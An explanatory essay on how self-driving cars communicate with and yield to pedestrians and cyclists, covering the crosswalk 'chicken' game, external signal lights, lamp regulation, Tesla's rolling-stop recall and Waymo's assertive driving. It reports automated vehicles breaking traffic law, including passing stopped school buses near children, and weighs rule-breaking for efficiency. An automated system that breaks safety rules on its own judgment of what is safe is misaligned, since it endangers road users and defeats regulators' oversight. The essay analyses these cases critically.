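Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide while a car 40 metres away approaches at 48 km/h (30 mph). The car will arrive in 3.0 seconds, and at a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second she needs 2.9 seconds to cross. If she sets off immediately, she gets across with the car about a metre away, but if she takes half a second to set off, she is still half a metre inside the lane when it arrives.

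Most people would wait. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal cite earlier research in which pedestrians started across when the gap was five seconds or more, which at this speed means a car at least 67 metres away. To go any sooner, she needs the car to give way. The braking it needs to stop within a distance d from a speed v is

v² / 2d = 13.3² / 80 ≈ 2.2 m/s²

This is much gentler than an emergency stop but two and a half times the average in Aachen. A driver who braked as gently as people did there would have had to start braking about 100 metres away.

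The car could also wait and brake hard. At 6 m/s² it needs only 14.8 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for another 1.9 seconds. The table compares both ways of braking with not stopping.

| Time from now | Brakes now at 2.2 m/s² | Brakes late at 6 m/s² | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m away, 48 km/h | 40 m away, 48 km/h | 40 m away, 48 km/h |
| 1 s | 28 m away, 40 km/h | 27 m away, 48 km/h | 27 m away, 48 km/h |
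| 2 s | 18 m away, 32 km/h | 13 m away, 46 km/h | 13 m away, 48 km/h |
| 3 s | 10 m away, 24 km/h | 4 m away, 24 km/h | at the crossing point |

For almost two seconds the late-braking car moves exactly like one that is going to drive through, and the pedestrian may conclude that it won't stop. If three drivers in ten give way on this street, and nine-tenths of those have visibly slowed when they are 25 metres away, then out of 100 cars, 3 are going to stop but have not yet slowed, and 70 are not going to stop. A car still at full speed at 25 metres therefore has a 3 in 73 chance of stopping, or about 4%. When the late-braking car does stop, the pedestrian's surprise is 4.6 bits on the measure that Waymo's researchers borrowed from information theory, and she has probably already stepped back.

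A car that brakes early takes 6.0 seconds to stop, against 4.1 for one that brakes late, so a pedestrian who waits for a complete stop waits longer for the early-braking car. Early braking helps pedestrians who start crossing while the car is still slowing. A pedestrian who sets off after one second is clear of the lane at 3.9 seconds. The early-braking car is then still about 5 metres away, travelling at 17 km/h, and can speed up again without having stopped. To make the same crossing in front of the late-braking car, she would have to step out before it began to brake, and its bumper would end up about ten centimetres from her path.

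Experimental results are mostly consistent with the arithmetic. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that early deceleration showed people that the car would give way, led them to start crossing sooner and left them comfortable. A Seoul experiment reported in *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) is less helpful. Its 37 participants crossed in front of a large virtual vehicle in an average of 8.5 seconds when it yielded quickly, 9.7 when it yielded slowly and 10.6 when it did not yield, but individual times varied by several seconds and the vehicles never exceeded 19 km/h. The paper also describes the quick-yielding vehicle as stopping from further away, but lists a shorter detection distance for it. All these results concern how people understood and felt about a virtual car, not how many collisions occurred.

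Pedestrians also judge gaps inconsistently. Some of the research summarised in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) found that, for the same arrival time, people step out more often in front of a faster car, probably because it is further away. A car three seconds away at 24 km/h is 20 metres off and must brake at 1.1 m/s² to stop, while one at 48 km/h is 40 metres off and must brake twice as hard. If people judge by distance, as drivers turning left at Jackson Hole did, they take more chances with the car that has to brake harder. The paper also reports that long waits make people accept shorter gaps.

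A self-driving car should therefore brake early and gently, as a driver does when giving way. It has reason to start braking earlier than most people would, and it can measure its own speed and the pedestrian's distance well enough to do so. At a junction like the one in Aachen, where every car slows anyway, it would also have to slow to clearly below the speed of a driver who is only being careful.

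### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) examines what happens when pedestrians are sure that the car will give way, unlike those discussed so far. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, treats a crossing as a game of chicken between pedestrian and car, in which the one that refuses to give way goes first.

A simple version needs only two quantities. Let crossing first be worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting be worth 0, and being hit cost her C. Let p be the chance that the car keeps going when she steps out. Stepping out is then worth

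(1 − p) − pC

on average, which is more than zero when p is below 1/(1 + C).

If a pedestrian considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as crossing first is good, she should step out only when the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all human drivers would brake for someone in the road, but if even one in a thousand is drunk or looking at a phone, the risk is a hundred times too high and she waits, even where the law gives her priority. A car that always yields removes that risk, so she gains by stepping out however bad being hit would be. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, an account of the model, describes the pedestrian as losing to the conventional car and beating the self-driving one. In a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball writes that the ride would feel to a passenger like a trip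 through streets full of small children with no adults watching them.

According to the model, drivers get their way at crossings partly because pedestrians fear that some of them drive badly. Pedestrians have learned to allow for this human failing, and a self-driving car without it loses time because they have less reason to yield. Designing the car to match human driving, including drunk driving, would restore the fear but would be indefensible.

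Two conditions limit the pedestrian's advantage. The first, which Millard-Ball himself states, is that the car must have enough room to brake. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 18 metres to stop from 48 km/h, but only 6 metres from 24 km/h. Someone who steps out 12 metres in front of the faster car gets hit, even if the car is programmed to yield. The game therefore favours pedestrians most on slow streets, where being hit is also less likely to kill them.

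The second condition is that people must believe p is tiny. The Register (2016) described Millard-Ball's view that they will either know this already or learn it from encounters with the cars. Such encounters are weak evidence, because a person who has stepped out in front of 1,000 self-driving cars without being hit can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 0.3%. For the pedestrian with C at 100,000, that limit is still 300 times too high. She would have to rely on the cars' general reputation instead, or take the risk without working it out, as people who dash across roads already do.

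### Do people take advantage?

Ten of the 52 people whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described road users taking advantage of self-driving cars' readiness to stop. One said that the cars are "very easy" to cut off and that pedestrians can count on them to stop. Another had found it fun to wait until the last second and step off the kerb, which was enough to make the car stop. Others described merging in front of a self-driving car, assuming it would brake.

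Caution was more common in the same interviews. Nineteen people said they were more careful or hesitant around driverless cars, 17 let the car go first and 15 kept a greater distance. One person preferred to wait for the car to pass rather than cross in front of it. These groups can overlap because each person could mention several behaviours. Most of the interviewees met such cars at least weekly, but judging by their answers, they had not all learned to walk out in front of them at will. Ten called the car's behaviour predictable, while 18 said they were unsure what it would do next, which would make it hard for them to exploit.

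The interviews cannot show how common each response is. The researchers counted what people chose to mention, and some may have kept quiet about bullying a robotaxi. The researchers also recruited seven participants from an online forum for self-driving-car enthusiasts, and finished the interviews before Waymo's cars began driving in the more assertive style that newspapers described in 2025.

Findings from other work are also mixed. Large and colleagues mention earlier field studies in which people behaved aggressively towards apparently driverless cars or played with them to test their sensors. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, summarise research in which people expected self-driving cars to yield more readily and took more risks as a result, along with a study in which people behaved no differently. Their own survey of 212 people covers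 intentions, and respondents rated their experience of fully self-driving cars at 1.67 out of 5 on average. According to the virtual-reality review, if the virtual car always stops, participants may come to expect it and step straight out. This is a problem for experiments, but it is also a small-scale version of what Millard-Ball predicts.

Waymo provides half a million paid rides a week, so exploitation has not made robotaxis unworkable. But his prediction was about cities where self-driving cars dominate, and in today's traffic a person may well be driving the next car. A pedestrian who gets into the habit of stepping out has to tell the two kinds of car apart every time.

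### Answers to the game

Cities can change what pedestrians and self-driving cars each stand to gain. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could remove crossings, fence off pavements and enforce the rules against jaywalking, or they could accept the pedestrians' advantage and give them more of the street. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a game between cyclists and self-driving cars in which, with modified payoffs, the stable outcome is that the cyclist yields and the car goes. Calculations like this show what rational players would do under the new payoffs, but not how high a fence or how large a fine a city would need to produce them.

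The more radical answer is to have the car occasionally not yield. Soni and Fox (2026) tested this with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into short turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle simultaneously choose whether to go fast or slow, and both measure every outcome, including a collision, in seconds. As they get closer, each becomes more likely to slow down, but never certain to.

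A one-turn version shows why a small threat can be enough. Suppose yielding delays the pedestrian by one second, and a collision is as bad for her as a delay of C seconds. If the vehicle keeps going with probability q, pressing on is as bad on average as a delay of qC seconds, so she has no reason to prefer it once q reaches 1/C. The vehicle therefore has to keep going only once in 100 encounters if C is 100, but once in three if C is 3.

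In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that carried a safety operator. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to step on every floor tile so that they walked at a similarly slow pace. In the recorded moments when the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of cases and the vehicle in 43%. This near-even split is not a good measure of the method, because the operator kept the contests close by moving the vehicle's starting point nearer after each loss and further back after each win. A more useful result is that pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts.

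The best fit came with C at only three seconds, although most people would give up far more time than that to avoid being run over. The car was moving at 0.2 metres per second, with an operator ready to cut the power, so people had little reason to fear for their lives. Soni and Fox suggest that they were also avoiding an invasion of their personal space. If so, a car might get pedestrians to yield by occasionally coming uncomfortably close, without any real danger of hitting them. That may be true at such a low speed, but at 30 km/h a near miss is only a fraction of a second from a collision.

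The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without an operator there to stop the vehicle. Like Millard-Ball's pedestrian, they acted aggressively because they knew the vehicle would stop.

A company that used this method on public roads would have to decide in advance how often its cars should not yield to a person in front of them. At a marked crossing where the pedestrian has priority, the company would be planning to break the law. Ordinary drivers use a milder approach that needs no threat. At the unmarked spot in Munich they kept going, which signalled to pedestrians not to expect a gap. A self-driving car could do the same where it has priority, holding a steady speed that still allows it to stop, and brake early and visibly wherever it is going to give way. Someone who steps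 out on purpose could still make the car stop, which would delay its passengers by a few seconds.

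## Cyclists, and external lights as a replacement for human signals

A cyclist often has cars beside or behind her and can't stop at once, whereas a pedestrian at the kerb faces the oncoming car and can step back. If the cyclist is riding at 20 km/h, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², she needs about 11 metres to stop, a distance she covers in about two seconds at that speed. She therefore has to know at least two seconds before their paths meet what a car will do.

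### What a cyclist has to predict

The best-known danger is a car that turns right (or left, where people drive on the left) across a cycle lane while a cyclist is going straight on. The car slows before the turn whether it will wait for her or cut in front of her, so she can infer little from the slowing alone. If she has to leave the lane to get round a parked van, she needs to know whether a car coming up behind will make room.

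A cyclist riding at 20 km/h can hardly watch a car that is overtaking her. At 48 km/h, the car gains on her at 28 km/h and closes the last 40 metres in about five seconds, most of which she spends looking ahead. She wants to know how much room it will leave. If the driver moves out early, she can glance back and see that the driver has noticed her. A driver who moves out at the last moment may leave just as much room, but she can't tell that beforehand. A self-driving car can move out early every time, and it has no reason to copy drivers who pass too close.

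Cyclists passing a stopped robotaxi also risk being hit by a door opened by a passenger, whom the driving software doesn't control. Waymo has called avoiding cycle lanes "too high a bar", according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026), so cyclists can expect to meet robotaxis in them.

In most of these situations, the rider also wants to know whether the car has detected her. In *Keep it Real*, Al-Taie, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023) used roadside observation and eye-tracking to study how cyclists and drivers establish this kind of awareness in real traffic. Cyclists looked over their shoulders when merging, which showed drivers what they intended to do and that they knew the car was there. Drivers did the same at roundabouts with vehicle signals and head movements.

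Al-Taie (2025), in *Overcoming Critical Interface Design Challenges for Automated Vehicle-Cyclist Interaction*, warns that automation will remove exchanges between drivers and cyclists and make cycling less safe. That may overstate the loss, since a self-driving car still has indicators and drivers rarely gesture to pedestrians anyway. But cyclists will no longer be able to see a driver's head turn, which is their evidence that somebody has looked.

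The car also has to interpret the cyclist's movements. A Waymo patent application published in November 2026 describes software that would recognise from body posture that a cyclist or pedestrian is falling, so that the car could brake or swerve. The application does not show that any robotaxi can do this yet. Hand signals are hard to test because a car that misreads one could injure the cyclist. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) avoids this risk by putting a real automated car and a real cyclist on separate test benches and having them meet in a shared virtual street. The car followed much the same paths as on a proving ground, but the virtual rider's arm lagged by different amounts when rising and falling. Engineers would have to fix that before using the setup to time a car's response to a signal.

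Even if a self-driving car recognises a cyclist's arm signal perfectly, the cyclist can't tell that it has until the car responds. It could slow down and let the gap widen, as a considerate driver does, or it could switch on a light.

### Announcing instead of imitating

External lights offer an alternative to human-like driving. If a car can announce its intent clearly, people no longer need to infer it from human-like motion, and engineers can choose the motion for safety or comfort. Designers have proposed text on the windscreen, LED strips, symbols projected onto the road, and faces or animal features. The kind of message matters more than the hardware used to display it.

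When a car has stopped before turning across a cycle lane, a state display shows only that the automated system is driving, an intent display shows that the car is giving way, and an instruction display signals the cyclist to go. The instruction display is the riskiest, because even if the car is sure to wait, the van in the next lane may not. The intent display comes closest to replacing a driver's wave. The state display doesn't help the cyclist with this turn, but people would need to know that a machine is driving before they could learn its own style of driving.

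Al-Taie's thesis brings together ten studies, including observations of real traffic and tests of displays outdoors and in simulators. Based on these studies, Al-Taie favours a display that cyclists can see from anywhere around the car and that signals only "yielding" or "not yielding". A more elaborate message may work at one kind of junction but fail at another. The display should also be on the car or in the street, because cyclists shouldn't have to carry a device on every trip, although some may want a wearable one as an extra.

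### One light, three kinds of road user

*eHMI for All*, published in April 2026, used a virtual-reality experiment to test whether one such light could serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The 40 participants were aged 21 to 30, mostly German and mostly students. Each played all three roles: on foot, on a stationary bicycle with a fan for wind, and at a steering wheel with pedals.

The light was a cyan band around all four sides of the car. It pulsed slowly when the car was giving way. As pedestrians, participants crossed a two-lane road where one self-driving car in the near lane stopped for them. As cyclists, they had priority and rode straight past a junction where self-driving cars were turning right across their path. As drivers, they turned left at the crossroads described earlier, where the law requires every vehicle to wait for another.

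Each role was tested with and without the light, and at three levels of distraction: no other people, people standing nearby, or someone crossing the participant's path. This made 18 conditions, each lasting about half a minute or less. Participants rated each condition, and the headset recorded their position and gaze.

| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3), all roles | 0.64 | 1.62 |
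| Trust (1 to 5), all roles | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5), all roles | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20), all roles | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers: time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclists: time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |
| Pedestrians: time before entering the road | no significant difference | no significant difference |

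The ratings improved in every role, and the researchers found no sign that the size of the improvement depended on the role, except for usability. They conclude that one design can serve everybody. Cyclists still felt the least safe across all conditions, rating their safety at 0.87, against 1.23 for pedestrians and 1.28 for drivers. They also trusted the car less than pedestrians did (3.21 against 3.53). The researchers attribute this to the cyclists' higher speed and longer stopping distance, and partly to the simulated bicycle's slow brakes.

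The effects on people's behaviour were more mixed than the effects on their feelings. With the light, drivers spent about 1.3 seconds less before the junction and cyclists spent 1.4 seconds more, although the cyclists' total time did not change significantly. The light made no significant difference to pedestrians. Cyclists also looked at the self-driving cars more when the light was there, except when people were standing nearby. Perhaps they were waiting for the light to come on. A cyclist who has priority would ordinarily keep going, but a light may make her wait for permission.

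The timing probably made this worse. The light seems to have started blinking only after the car had stopped, and some participants complained that this was too late. The researchers recommend signalling while the car is still three to five seconds away. At that point, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h and due to reach the junction at the same time as the car would be 17 to 28 metres from the junction and could still stop comfortably.

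The light did help cyclists notice the self-driving car sooner in the busiest scene, where pedestrians were crossing ahead. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that riders first looked at the car at about 7.0 seconds without the light and 3.7 seconds with it. In the quieter scenes, the light made almost no difference.

There are two reasons to discount the gains in trust. First, the instructions in the appendix told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, although the method section says the light was left unexplained to test whether people understood it intuitively. Second, the car gave way every time. The ratings therefore show that people like a signal when they know its meaning and it is always true, but not whether someone who hadn't been told the meaning would understand it, or what would happen the first time it was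 wrong.

### Several readers, several makers

A band of light around a car is visible to everyone nearby, so it can't be directed at one person the way a driver's wave can. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian crossing from the left while a cyclist comes up on its right. The cyclist sees the light, thinks it is meant for her and rides on, and the car turns into her path as soon as the pedestrian is clear. Designers could reply that the light should describe only the car's own movement. If it meant "this car is staying where it is" and went out well before the car moved, it would be true for everyone who saw it.

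The light's message would still apply only to that car. In the pedestrian scenes of *eHMI for All*, the human-driven cars in the far lane never stopped, so anyone who took the light to mean that the whole road was safe to cross would have walked into traffic. Giving each kind of road user a separate message would not solve this, and the researchers argue that it would clutter the car and be harder to learn. However, they tested one yielding car and one intended recipient at a time, so how a crowd would interpret the light is still unknown.

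Displays that differ between makers cause another problem. Suppose 100 self-driving cars approach cyclists, 50 of them will give way, and half of each group carry an intent light. Then 25 cars light up and 75 stay dark, but 25 of the dark cars will also give way, or one in three. If every car had the light, a dark one would never give way, and the rider would know to brake. The obvious solution is a common standard, and one participant wanted the same signals on every car because otherwise they would be "too confusing and too hard to learn". Others suggested amber or red, which already have meanings on the road. A worldwide standard may also have to account for local habits. Al-Taie, quoted in the University of Glasgow's *Research casts new light on bike safety* (2024), wanted to test displays abroad because the language of the roads may vary between countries.

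Reliance is harder to deal with, because it grows as the light becomes more reliable. If a car with its light on gives way 999 times in 1,000, the exception has a surprise of 10 bits, nearly twice that of the car that stopped at a green light in the earlier example. A cyclist who has stopped checking the car's speed will have no warning of it. The gaze recordings are somewhat reassuring, because nobody in the experiment looked at the cars less when they had the light, but a person can look at a light without judging how fast the car is going. Engineers could wire the light to come on only while the car is braking or stationary. This would prevent the worst contradictions between the light and the car's movement, but the light would then partly repeat what the car is already doing.

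Blind pedestrians can't see a car's external lights. *eHMI for All* cites earlier research which found that people with impaired vision preferred clear speech. Speech or another sound could help them, but everyone else on the street would hear it too. A cyclist with good eyesight can't see a lamp on the bonnet of a car behind her either, so she can't use it to judge how much room the car will leave as it passes.

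### Motion as the display

In 2019 Dylan Moore and colleagues argued in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's motion may be enough of a signal in routine encounters. Their evidence included a street test in which pedestrians crossed in front of a car with a hidden driver and no added lights. The hidden-driver studies at Stanford and Nottingham also support this view. Motion is also more practical in some ways, because people can understand it without knowing a light code and nobody has to agree on a colour.

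*eHMI for All* replies that a car's motion is clear when it is obviously coming or has obviously stopped, but not in between, when slowing can mean yielding, caution or uncertainty. The junction in Aachen supports this, since drivers there began slowing at the same distance whether or not they were going to give way. But the experiment only compared cars that moved in the same way, with and without a light. It did not include a car that braked earlier or stopped further back to make its intent clear. The results therefore show that adding a light is better than adding nothing, but not whether it is better than clearer driving.

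At the junction, the light saved time for drivers in a deadlock. Their cars were standing still, so motion could convey little. The light saved no time for pedestrians watching a car pull up, and cyclists, who clearly had priority, took longer with it. The better-supported design is therefore a car that shows its intent by braking early and leaving room, and uses a light only in stand-offs; a light adds nothing for overtaking.

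Neither kind of signal helps when the car has made the wrong decision, because a signal can only announce what the software has decided to do. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) examines whether research in the field is converging, diverging or stalling. It opens with the pedestrian killed by an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and describes the causes as technical and procedural.

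### What regulators allow

The United States did not require external lights on self-driving cars in 2026, and the United Nations rules for them were still a draft in November. Both have focused on lights that show whether a car is driving itself, rather than what it is about to do.

The federal road-safety regulator NHTSA announced a proposal on 23 October to let makers fit cyan marker lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). Driverless cars without them would remain legal, Potter explains in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. Cars with the lamps would carry four to eight, lit steadily whenever the system was driving and nobody had to watch the road. Makers could not add more cyan lights along the body. The band in *eHMI for All* would break the proposed rule because it pulses and because it runs round the car. Its colour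 would also be a problem, since cyan would mean "the system is driving" on one car and "I am giving way" on another. A different colour might not be enough, because the existing American standard already forbids any additional lamp that makes the required ones less effective, as Smith points out in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*.

The UN drafts have become less demanding. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June proposal from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, would have made blue-green lamps mandatory. GTB's September draft set requirements for lamps "if fitted" and included tentative wording that would allow their use to be prohibited. Another September proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows UN vehicle rules, would forbid flashing. Germany has allowed Mercedes to test turquoise lamps nationwide until July 2028, according to Interia's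 *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*.

A state lamp would help people learn how self-driving cars behave, but it would also help people take advantage of them, because a pedestrian could tell which cars are sure to stop. For now, people seem more inclined to keep away. China submitted a survey of 4,865 people to the UN task force's meeting on 26 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In it, 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down in response to a self-driving car, and 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to avoid one. These are stated intentions, which may fade as the cars become familiar. Of those surveyed, 83.6% were in favour of the lamps.

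The lamp is useful only if cars without a working self-driving system never show it. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith found display cars from more than one manufacturer that had turquoise lights but only driver assistance. If such cars show the lights on the road, a cyclist who sees turquoise will not know whether the person behind the wheel is supposed to be watching for her.

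## Copying drivers' rule-breaking: Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's assertive driving

Many American drivers slow down, look and roll through stop signs at quiet junctions. In October 2020 Tesla added this behavior to Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system. Tesla described how the feature worked in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that carmakers must file with the regulator NHTSA when they recall a vehicle.

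If the driver had enabled the feature, the car could go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. It had to be approaching at less than that speed, with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. According to Motor Authority, drivers enabled the feature by choosing the "Assertive" mode over "Average" or "Chill".

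The feature was in use for 15 months. The Drive reports that several Twitter users complained to NHTSA about it. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022, and the next day decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. It switched the feature off with an over-the-air update. The company knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused.

### Why a common habit counted as a defect

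States set the rules for stop signs, and most require a full stop. NHTSA does not enforce state traffic law, but it can act on defects that affect safety. In *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, its letter to owners, Tesla accepted that the rolling-stop feature was such a defect because entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. NHTSA gave the same reason when it acknowledged the recall. Neither estimated the size of the increase.

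Tesla had a case for the feature, because a car moving at 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) can stop within 1.8 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². The software also checked more things before rolling through a stop sign than most drivers who do the same. But those checks depended on what the software had detected, and a full stop is most useful when the software has missed something. Braking from that speed to a standstill at 2 m/s² and pulling away at the same rate adds about 1.3 seconds. In that time a cyclist riding at 20 km/h travels seven metres, which may be far enough to emerge from behind a parked van.

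The seven conditions also rule out the usual argument for human-like driving, that other people can predict it, because the car rolled only when the software had detected nobody near the junction. The one likely exception is a driver coming up behind, who may expect the car to roll and have to brake when it doesn't, though that driver should be leaving enough room anyway. Otherwise the benefit went to the people in the car, who saved a second or two.

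When a company programs its cars to break a traffic law, that one decision applies to the whole fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rolling stop in ten million ends in a collision and that each car makes ten a day. On average, one car would crash about every 2,700 years, and a fleet of 53,822 cars would have a crash about every 19 days. The same number of human drivers with the same habit would crash just as often.

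After removing the feature, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the system in February 2023, partly because of incomplete stops (Fortune, 2023). The other reasons included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and failing to follow speed limits. A car can evidently reproduce drivers' bad habits, or behave in ways that resemble them, without a feature written for that purpose.

### Waymo's cars stop deferring

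Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco used to have a reputation for caution. According to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, a driver who reached a stop sign at the same time as a Waymo could count on it to wait. One regular passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, avoided the cars for trips downtown because they were not agile enough. Her robotaxi once waited for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

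By June 2025 Waymo's cars were driving differently. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting their behaviour, took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride to observe the changes. According to a summary by the local news site SFist, the cars now started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do, although it is technically against the rules. Riggs generally saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

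Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told the Journal that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. David Margines, another product director, told the Chronicle that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what people expect of other humans on the road. He also said that the new behaviour had made the cars safer, but SFist noted that it had not seen the data, and crash records are needed to judge the effect on injuries.

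Ludwick's example was a delivery lorry stopped in the lane on a road with a double yellow line. For the driver behind, the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against obstructing traffic. A person would go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do too.

Other incidents are harder to defend. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. The Waymo that the Journal saw leave a four-way stop out of turn changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo on a crossing when it began to accelerate. One San Francisco resident had heard from a friend that a Waymo had slowed at a junction without quite stopping, though Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

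The last of these reports is second-hand, and a newspaper looking for robotaxis that drive like cabbies will find the striking cases. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear which of them Waymo intended. A police officer at the roadside can't tell whether the car in San Bruno followed a plan that allowed for some illegal turns, which would be a copied norm, or its software missed the sign, which would be an error.

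Schreiber's case is the most relevant to Margines's point about predictability. Many human drivers move off as soon as a pedestrian is out of the way, but this car took him "off guard", and he then thought Waymo had changed the programming. He seems to have learned to expect deference from a Waymo. An update that makes a fleet drive more like humans can therefore make it less predictable for a while to the people who knew it best. Human drivers change their habits individually, so pedestrians never have to relearn how all of them behave in one summer. The drivers stuck behind Jeffries's robotaxi probably had the opposite experience, since they would have expected any normal car to pull out and go round.

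Robotaxi companies also have a commercial reason to make their cars assertive, which has little to do with being understood by other road users. People who know that a car will always give way can go first and delay it, as the crosswalk game showed, and those delays matter to a company that sells journeys.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished picking up or dropping off children. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo broke this rule in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove down the full length of the other side, past the stop arm.

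NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that there had been other cases. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo under what circumstances its cars may pass a stopped school bus, and whether the company believed this to be legal.

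A week later Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

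Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. The company chose a recall rather than argue that its cars did no worse than those drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that high standards meant recognising "when our behavior should be better".

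Every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update was complete. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

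At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did, so a car that copied them would have broken the law sooner.

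The evidence so far ties the violations to a feature for keeping out of the way of buses, which sounds more like courtesy than aggression. Waymo's recall report does not mention the assertive style, and dates the fault to a release about two months after the Chronicle's ride. The question and the wrong answer in January have no obvious connection to assertiveness either, and NHTSA is still looking for the causes of the other late cases. The bus does resemble Ludwick's lorry, though, because in each case the software drives on when a rule about not obstructing others outweighs a rule about staying put. That is usually sensible with the lorry, but it sent cars past children when the obstacle was a school bus.

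### The double yellow line as a test case

Specialists mostly accept that a self-driving car may cross a solid line to pass an obstruction. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, and showed them a short video. In the video, an automated car on a road with a solid double yellow line comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The car has no safe passing zone in view, but the opposite lane is empty at that moment.

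The only legal expert was also the only one to say outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, arguing that a queue behind the cyclist would frustrate drivers and create other risks, and that she might find a car close behind her stressful. One thought human drivers would find it "stupid" to wait behind her with an empty lane alongside.

The researchers asked what the car *would* do, and only some of the experts went on to say what it *should* do, so the answers do not amount to a 17-to-one vote. Several predictions involved a human driver taking over from the system, which cannot happen in a robotaxi. One human-factors specialist appears in the paper both as an advocate of strict rule-following and among those who wanted the car to overtake. Nobody interviewed the cyclist, who would bear most of the risk along with any oncoming driver.

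Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as it stays fully safe. The car should still obey the law by default, with tightly limited exceptions for values that matter more.

The phrase about staying fully safe is a problem because someone has to judge what counts as safe. Tesla's engineers presumably thought that seven conditions kept a rolling stop safe, and the feature made journeys slightly quicker and smoother. The second guideline would therefore seem to permit it, but NHTSA did not. A guideline allows too much if it lets a company break a rule for comfort and judge the danger itself.

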